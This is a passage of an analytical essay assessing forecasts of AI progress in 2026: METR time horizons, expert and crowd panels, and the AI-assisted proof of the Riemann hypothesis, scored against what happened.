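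The choice of doubling rate matters a great deal even over one year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double 1.86 times in that period, growing by a factor of 3.6 to about 18 hours. The next table gives the same calculation for the faster rates and scores each rate against a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, in late November 2026.

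| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Late November 2026 | End of 2026 | Share of gain forecast, to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 16 hours | 18 hours | 0.33 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 40 hours | 48 hours | 1.0 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 50 hours | 61 hours | 1.3 |

These forecasts are reconstructed. The measurement of "about a working week" is too imprecise to show which of the last two rows is more accurate, but it does rule out the first row as a central estimate. A forecaster could have chosen a faster rate without hindsight, because Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time was public by August 2025. That rate gives 33 hours for late November 2026.

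The trend stayed exponential, but the estimated doubling time was wrong. METR prefers an exponential because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted worse for AIs released up to March 2025, and because it has seen no slowing that would suit an S-curve. But a doubling time that falls from seven months to under four would also result from fitting exponentials to growth that is faster than exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the task results, tested four shapes of growth that fit about equally well and gave quite different forecasts. It forecasts a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is exponential, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if growth is faster than that.

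### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the number because recent progress might have been faster.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 came out the next month at about 12 hours, which already covered more than a third of the rise she had forecast for the year. On 5 March, Cotra, by then a METR employee, called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. Because the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, she relied more on results from individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and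 a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

Her March guess of 100 hours may turn out to be as far off as her January median of 24. If the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will end the year at about 52 hours, roughly one doubling above the January forecast and one below the March guess. She still had a sound reason to abandon the January forecast, because she no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by December.

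In April, Lee expected slower progress. He assumed the time horizon would double every six or seven months and expected it to reach 40 hours some time in 2027. If GPT-6 Astra has reached 40 hours, his waiting-time ratio is between 1.2 and 2.8.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute reports each group's results separately and repeats some questions in later waves. It can see how the same people changed their minds because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, whereas the surveys of machine learning researchers used a new sample each time.

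Experts and superforecasters changed their AI forecasts only slightly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One repeated question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The average expert answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster answer from 7.50 to 7.89. Another question was when more than half the panel will agree that human-level AI has arrived, a wording that avoids the usual argument over whether it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050.

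The time-horizon questions used 80% success, and the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was 18 minutes below the experts'. METR says a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so Anthropic and its testers probably had this evidence while many panellists were still answering.

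The medians look like an extension of the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December takes 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months. A four-month doubling would have given 6.4 hours. The later dates imply a sharp slowdown as well. Experts who expect 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in the middle of 2030 are allowing almost three years for one doubling. (They are medians of two separate questions, so perhaps few individuals hold both views.)

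METR's November figure of a working week seems to be the time horizon at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5, it is about seven hours, twice what the experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year.

### The AI 2027 curve

In the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve grows faster than an exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The scenario's forecasters thought this plausible because an AI that can do tasks lasting several years may need few extra skills to do longer ones.

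Lifland and Kokotajlo published a graph in April 2025 that contained an error and did not match a central run of their model. At the end of 2025, they graded both the graph's curve and the central run, using the 80% horizon. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the central run and 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. They add that their newer model would have scored between the two.

Only the 0.66 score is based on the forecast readers saw in advance. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post read the published curve as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter argued that no AI would reach four hours that year, since GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The commenter was right, as the longest 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

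The corrected curve also becomes much harder to match in 2026, reaching about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of the year. To get there from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May, the horizon would have to double every six or seven weeks. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 14 hours.

### Few tasks and wide intervals

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. That left few tasks near the horizons of the newest AIs. The critique *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where it placed the frontier progress of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were hacking contests,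 a skill that companies had reason not to train. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on a few contests of the right type.

The problem got worse when Opus 4.6 began to solve the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. METR then had almost no tasks that the model couldn't do, so it couldn't put an upper bound on the model's time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours (probably the figure before the March correction) to 8 or 20 hours. In May METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

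Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Most experienced programmers would also have to take leave from their jobs. The November update includes much longer tasks, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for these tasks as estimates.

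Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. A team can split a month of programming into pieces, though it can't usefully split the debugging of one test. An AI that reliably finishes 80-hour pieces might complete projects of any size if other AIs could divide up the work. She thinks this approach probably won't fully succeed, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

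METR's staff accept most of this. David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement of Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy". In a note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the horizons are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The author still stood by the core results.

### Human times

The chart measures tasks in human time, which METR doesn't know exactly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The tasks that people did attempt typically had about four attempts each.

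METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires to do the tasks know less about a project than those who already work on it. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

Neither bias changes the growth rate much. If every human time is too long by the same factor, each horizon is too long by that factor too, and the line moves up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, because the human times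 for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. Testing for this requires data that METR hasn't released.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes progress after GPT-4 look faster than it was. The AIs of 2025 and 2026 all have time horizons longer than 30 minutes.

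The 80% horizon is riskier to interpret than the 50% one. The reanalysis that compared four shapes of growth concluded that METR overstates the 80% horizons about tenfold, because its method ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. An AI that handles the typical one-hour task 80% of the time will do worse across all one-hour tasks, since some are far harder than their length suggests. If this is right, the LEAP forecasts and the *AI 2027* curve can still be scored against METR's numbers, but those numbers don't show how long a task an AI can do reliably.

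### Whether the curve fit produces the straight line

The critic who counted the 14 tasks also suspected that the exponential trend was nearly automatic. The critic assumed a β of 0.7, used only each AI's overall accuracy without regard to which tasks it solved, and got almost the same straight line.

A METR employee replied that the logistic curve doesn't cause the trend, because several other curves give the same one. The employee instead gave two reasons for it: METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and the AIs' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each extra few points of accuracy then multiplies the horizon. One commenter pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

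The reply defends the curve fit but concedes part of the objection, since the steepness of the chart depends on how human times convert accuracy into hours. But the method doesn't require accuracy to rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation doesn't use release dates, so the growth over time is a real finding, which they don't dispute. The trend has been useful for predicting METR's next measurement, whatever its cause. It doesn't show whether an AI with a doubled horizon is twice as useful.

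### Work inside the AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their AIs do the companies' own research work. He converted Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve overshot both companies' figures by a factor of more than 110. For the best AIs on 1 September, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

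METR had warned of a gap this large. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. It also found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. Naam's levels are therefore much stronger evidence against forecasters who took the chart as a measure of real work than against METR. The levels also depend on his conversion, because he compared the companies' figures with estimated horizons, not measured ones.

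His claim about growth matters more for forecasting. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend, whereas METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. The record covers only four months at one company, but if the slower growth holds up, the doubling time on tests doesn't apply to research. METR's November update offers some support. In one of its new tests, AIs designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

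Other evidence from the same month suggests the opposite. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model, which relies heavily on time horizons, had given less than a 4% chance of that large a speed-up from AI by November. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, while Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of such AI before 2029.

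Both findings could be true, because researchers can give an AI many short tasks and check each one. But outsiders can't verify the estimate that changed these forecasts, since Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

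## The Riemann hypothesis, 2026: forecasting a single proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day METR published its latest time horizons. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the median forecast on Metaculus only days earlier was that the proof would come in 2035.

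In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which it equals 0, all lie on a single line, the critical line, apart from a regular set that mathematicians understand. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives an easier version. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The actual number of primes up to n should then differ from the expected number by no more than roughly √n. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498, so the gap is about 130, well under the √n of 1,000.

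Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

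### The results that came before

The proof ended a run of results that had begun four months earlier. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July. In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous bound of 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described this result as an unintended by-product of a request to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine reported that Alpöge announced further results later that month, on the six-dimensional sphere and, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, on the Euler equations for fluids.

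In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow sometimes give an infinite speed. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as is the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and before September mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

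On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. One proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line. The best earlier limit was 1/2, and the Riemann hypothesis requires 0. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarises Alpöge's timeline, which starts with another OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. Anyone forecasting in the next four days was in the same position as people who bet on Go after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but before the result was public.

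### The recorded forecasts

In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel, LEAP, a similar question: how likely is AI to solve, or "substantially assist in solving", a Millennium problem? LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about mid-2038. For 2030, the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost identical to the experts'.

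*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from members of the public with their accuracy in other studies. The less accurate forecasters expected faster progress on the Millennium question. The correlation was weak, but selecting forecasters with better records would have moved the forecast slightly the wrong way.

In July 2025, 65 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of April 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis, which the site displayed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). That November, 21 forecasters on another Metaculus question had a date of December 2059 for the same event. The median date for the next solution of any Millennium problem was September 2031, and forecasters on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve it.

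The table counts the Navier–Stokes result as the event for questions about any Millennium problem, without applying the Clay Institute's rules for now. It omits the ratio where the actual wait was a month or less.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date forecast | Miss | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI solves a famous open problem | 2050 | 24 years late | 9 |
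| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Navier–Stokes | January to July 2026 | 2–8 months early | 0.6–0.9 |
| Metaculus, 65 people | July 2025 | Riemann | April 2044 | 17 years late | 14 |
| LEAP experts | September 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem | about 2038 | 12 years late | 13 |
| Metaculus, 61 people | November 2025 | next Millennium problem | September 2031 | 5 years late | 7 |
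| Metaculus, 21 people | November 2025 | Riemann | December 2059 | 33 years late | 34 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann | 2040s | 13–23 years late | 38–67 |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | Riemann | 2050 | 23 years late | – |
| Metaculus | mid-November 2026 | Riemann | 2035 | 8–9 years late | – |

Tao's date is second-hand, from Häggström.

Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Häggström and Mowshowitz both report the same Metaculus median, but a median doesn't show how much probability forecasters gave to early dates. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance of a proof by June 2030. If that chance was spread evenly over the five years, they gave about a 7% chance of a proof by 20 November 2026. On that assumption, the proof was a surprise, but a much smaller one than the median alone suggests.

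Low forecasts had also been right until then. Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance that an AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by July 2025 (*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). Manifold traders gave a 1% chance that an AI would write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 (*Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*). Both forecasts had Brier scores very close to 0, while a confident forecast of a proof would have scored very badly on either question.

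### Whether crowds updated enough

Between July and mid-November 2026, the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s to 2035. In those four months, AI settled another Millennium problem and came closer to settling the hypothesis than anyone had before. Mowshowitz thinks the 2035 figure is a little unfair to the crowd, because many users don't return to update their forecasts. He assumes the crowd's real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but still well after 2026.

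The crowd's earlier movements don't look much like responses to evidence either. On another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predicted when an AI would solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, their median was December 2033. By July 2025, it had moved to July 2036, and the chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 28%. Only 14 to 16 people had forecast, so two new forecasters could have caused most of the change.

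The reaction after 20 November was much larger. Kalshi's price for someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the new price an overreaction. Nobody can score the new price yet, but the jump resembles how Metaculus users cut Lee Sedol's chances after two defeats.

The Riemann proof arguably warranted a stronger reaction than the 722 manuscripts. Yudkowsky pointed out that the earlier successes might have been the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The companies published the problems their models had solved, and outsiders had no list of the ones the models had failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so its proof didn't have that selection bias.

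The lowest forecast came from an AI, Claude. In an answer that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The historical rate of solving Millennium problems gives a similar number. Up to September 2026, the problems had been open for a combined total of about 160 years, and people had solved one. That is 0.6% per problem per year, or 0.07% in 40 days. The stale Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.9% over 40 days, if the chance was the same every day. Asked about its error, Claude concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence that somebody might already have a proof.

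### Substitutes for a trend

Forecasters could plot chess ratings or scores on the MATH benchmark over time, but a theorem is either proved or not, so there is no comparable trend leading up to a proof. In 2025 or 2026, anyone who wanted to extrapolate a trend had to use one from something else, and there were three plausible candidates. The forecasts below are all reconstructed.

FrontierMath was the obvious benchmark to extrapolate. The highest score Epoch AI had recorded on it rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of that year. An S-curve through those two scores reaches 75% at the end of 2026 and 90% in September 2027. A forecaster who assumed that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis once it saturated FrontierMath would have been only ten months late, but there was no reason to choose that threshold beforehand. FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days and have answers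 that a program can check, while the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years. LEAP's experts clearly didn't equate the two, since their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2030 was 75% and their median probability for a Millennium problem by then was 20%.

Another option was to assume that every open Millennium problem has the same constant chance of being solved each year. After the Navier–Stokes result, taken here as 10 September, a forecaster could estimate that chance by dividing the number of solutions by the number of problem-years. The estimate depends almost entirely on when the count starts.

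| Counting starts | Solved | Problem-years | Chance per problem per year | Median date for Riemann | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, with the prizes | 2 | 161 | 1.2% | 2082 | about 290 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 4.1 | 21% | mid-2029 | 15 |
| 19 July 2026, with the Jacobian result | 1 | 0.87 | 68% | April 2027 | 3 |

The last row is the best, but it depends on a single solution in less than two months, and a forecaster would have had to decide in September that a new era had begun in July. Even then, the median was five months late.

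Mathematicians had also made measurable progress on the hypothesis itself. They had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line to 67.2% and reduced the largest possible distance from the line from 1/2 to 3/8, but neither trend could be used to predict the date of a proof. Even a proof that 100% of zeros lie on the line would show only that exceptions become vanishingly rare, not that there are none. In August, Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It may well have been right about the techniques, since Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov, who had proved the analogous statement for function fields. But readers who took the remark as a sign that a proof was far off were wrong.

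The other methods had the same gap. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody has a formula for how much compute it takes to prove a theorem. Specialists and crowds judged difficulty by how long people had failed, which is weak evidence of how hard a problem is for a machine. In November 2025, the 21 Metaculus forecasters expected solutions to the Yang–Mills problem in 2052, the Riemann hypothesis in 2059 and P versus NP in 2072. The Riemann hypothesis was the first of the three to be solved. Some people later suggested that it must have been easier than everyone thought, which is probably true, but nobody could have established that beforehand.

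LEAP panellists with high forecasts stressed that mathematics is verifiable, so an AI can check whether it is right. Those with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems use known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts that current AI couldn't supply. The proof suggests the first group had the better argument, though Alpöge says he had Claude combine two existing ideas and steered it to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him.

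### What counts as solving a Millennium problem

Most of these scores change if the written rules decide the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for that reason alone. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

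Even if OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof in a suitable journal on the day it was announced, the two years would not end until September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no.

| Forecaster | Probability by 2027 | Brier score if the proofs count | Brier score under Clay's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
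| Someone who foresaw the proofs and missed the rules | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The forecaster in the last row is invented, but the same problem will affect LEAP's published score for 2027. The score will reward people who expected nothing to happen as well as people who read the rules, and it will give almost no indication of who understood AI.

The 2030 question is still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, neither awards nor refuses the Riemann prize. The update calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but says that the path to rigorous human understanding will be arduous and that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable". Alpöge's proof has no conventional write-up, and the AI's own explanation runs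 to more than 250,000 pages, according to Häggström. The two-year waiting period may not start for some time.

The answer also depends on whether the AI must solve the problem or can assist. LEAP's broader wording covers AI help that a panel of five specialist mathematicians judges original, important and probably impossible without the AI. Alpöge's account of his work with Claude easily fits that wording, but not the Metaculus question about an AI operating independently. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had separate options for an AI and for a human–AI collaboration, and required publication in a prestigious journal. At different times before the spring of 2026, traders gave 3% to the AI and between 8% and 20% to the collaboration. Scientific American also reports a dispute over the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the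 problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denies.

Half-solved problems are harder still. The Yang–Mills problem asks for a proof that a quantum theory exists and that it has a "mass gap". *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the existence part in October, that five outside experts accepted the proof, and that the mass gap was still open in late November. On a yes-or-no question about solving the problem, the existence proof alone would count as a no.

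A forecast that names one lab can score well because another lab got the result first. In April 2026, traders gave 3% to Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. Anthropic found the first proof, so the traders' Brier score is about 0.001, even though a proof did arrive that year. Another Manifold market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, stood at 24%. Its title gave the end of 2028 as the deadline, but the market was due to close a year earlier.

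### Who expected it in time

Hardly anyone recorded a forecast of a Riemann proof by 2026. On the day of the announcement, a reader of Aaronson's blog claimed to have repeatedly predicted a proof and to have bet a penny that one would come by the end of 2027. The reader gave no method. Readers whose equally confident predictions had failed had no reason to comment.

Some forecasts about Millennium problems in general did better. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 55% on 2025 to 2029. Traders in a nearly identical Manifold market put 31% on the same years. Each market had about 50 traders, so the 55% may be due mostly to who happened to bet.

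Hassabis came closest. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" a Millennium problem and would do it within a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its solution 20 months after his statement. According to LEAP's report, panellists with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low ones ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, which was twice the panel's median. He had no trend to go on, so he tried to judge whether the head of a company working on the problem was exaggerating. In June 2025, however, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of these problems.
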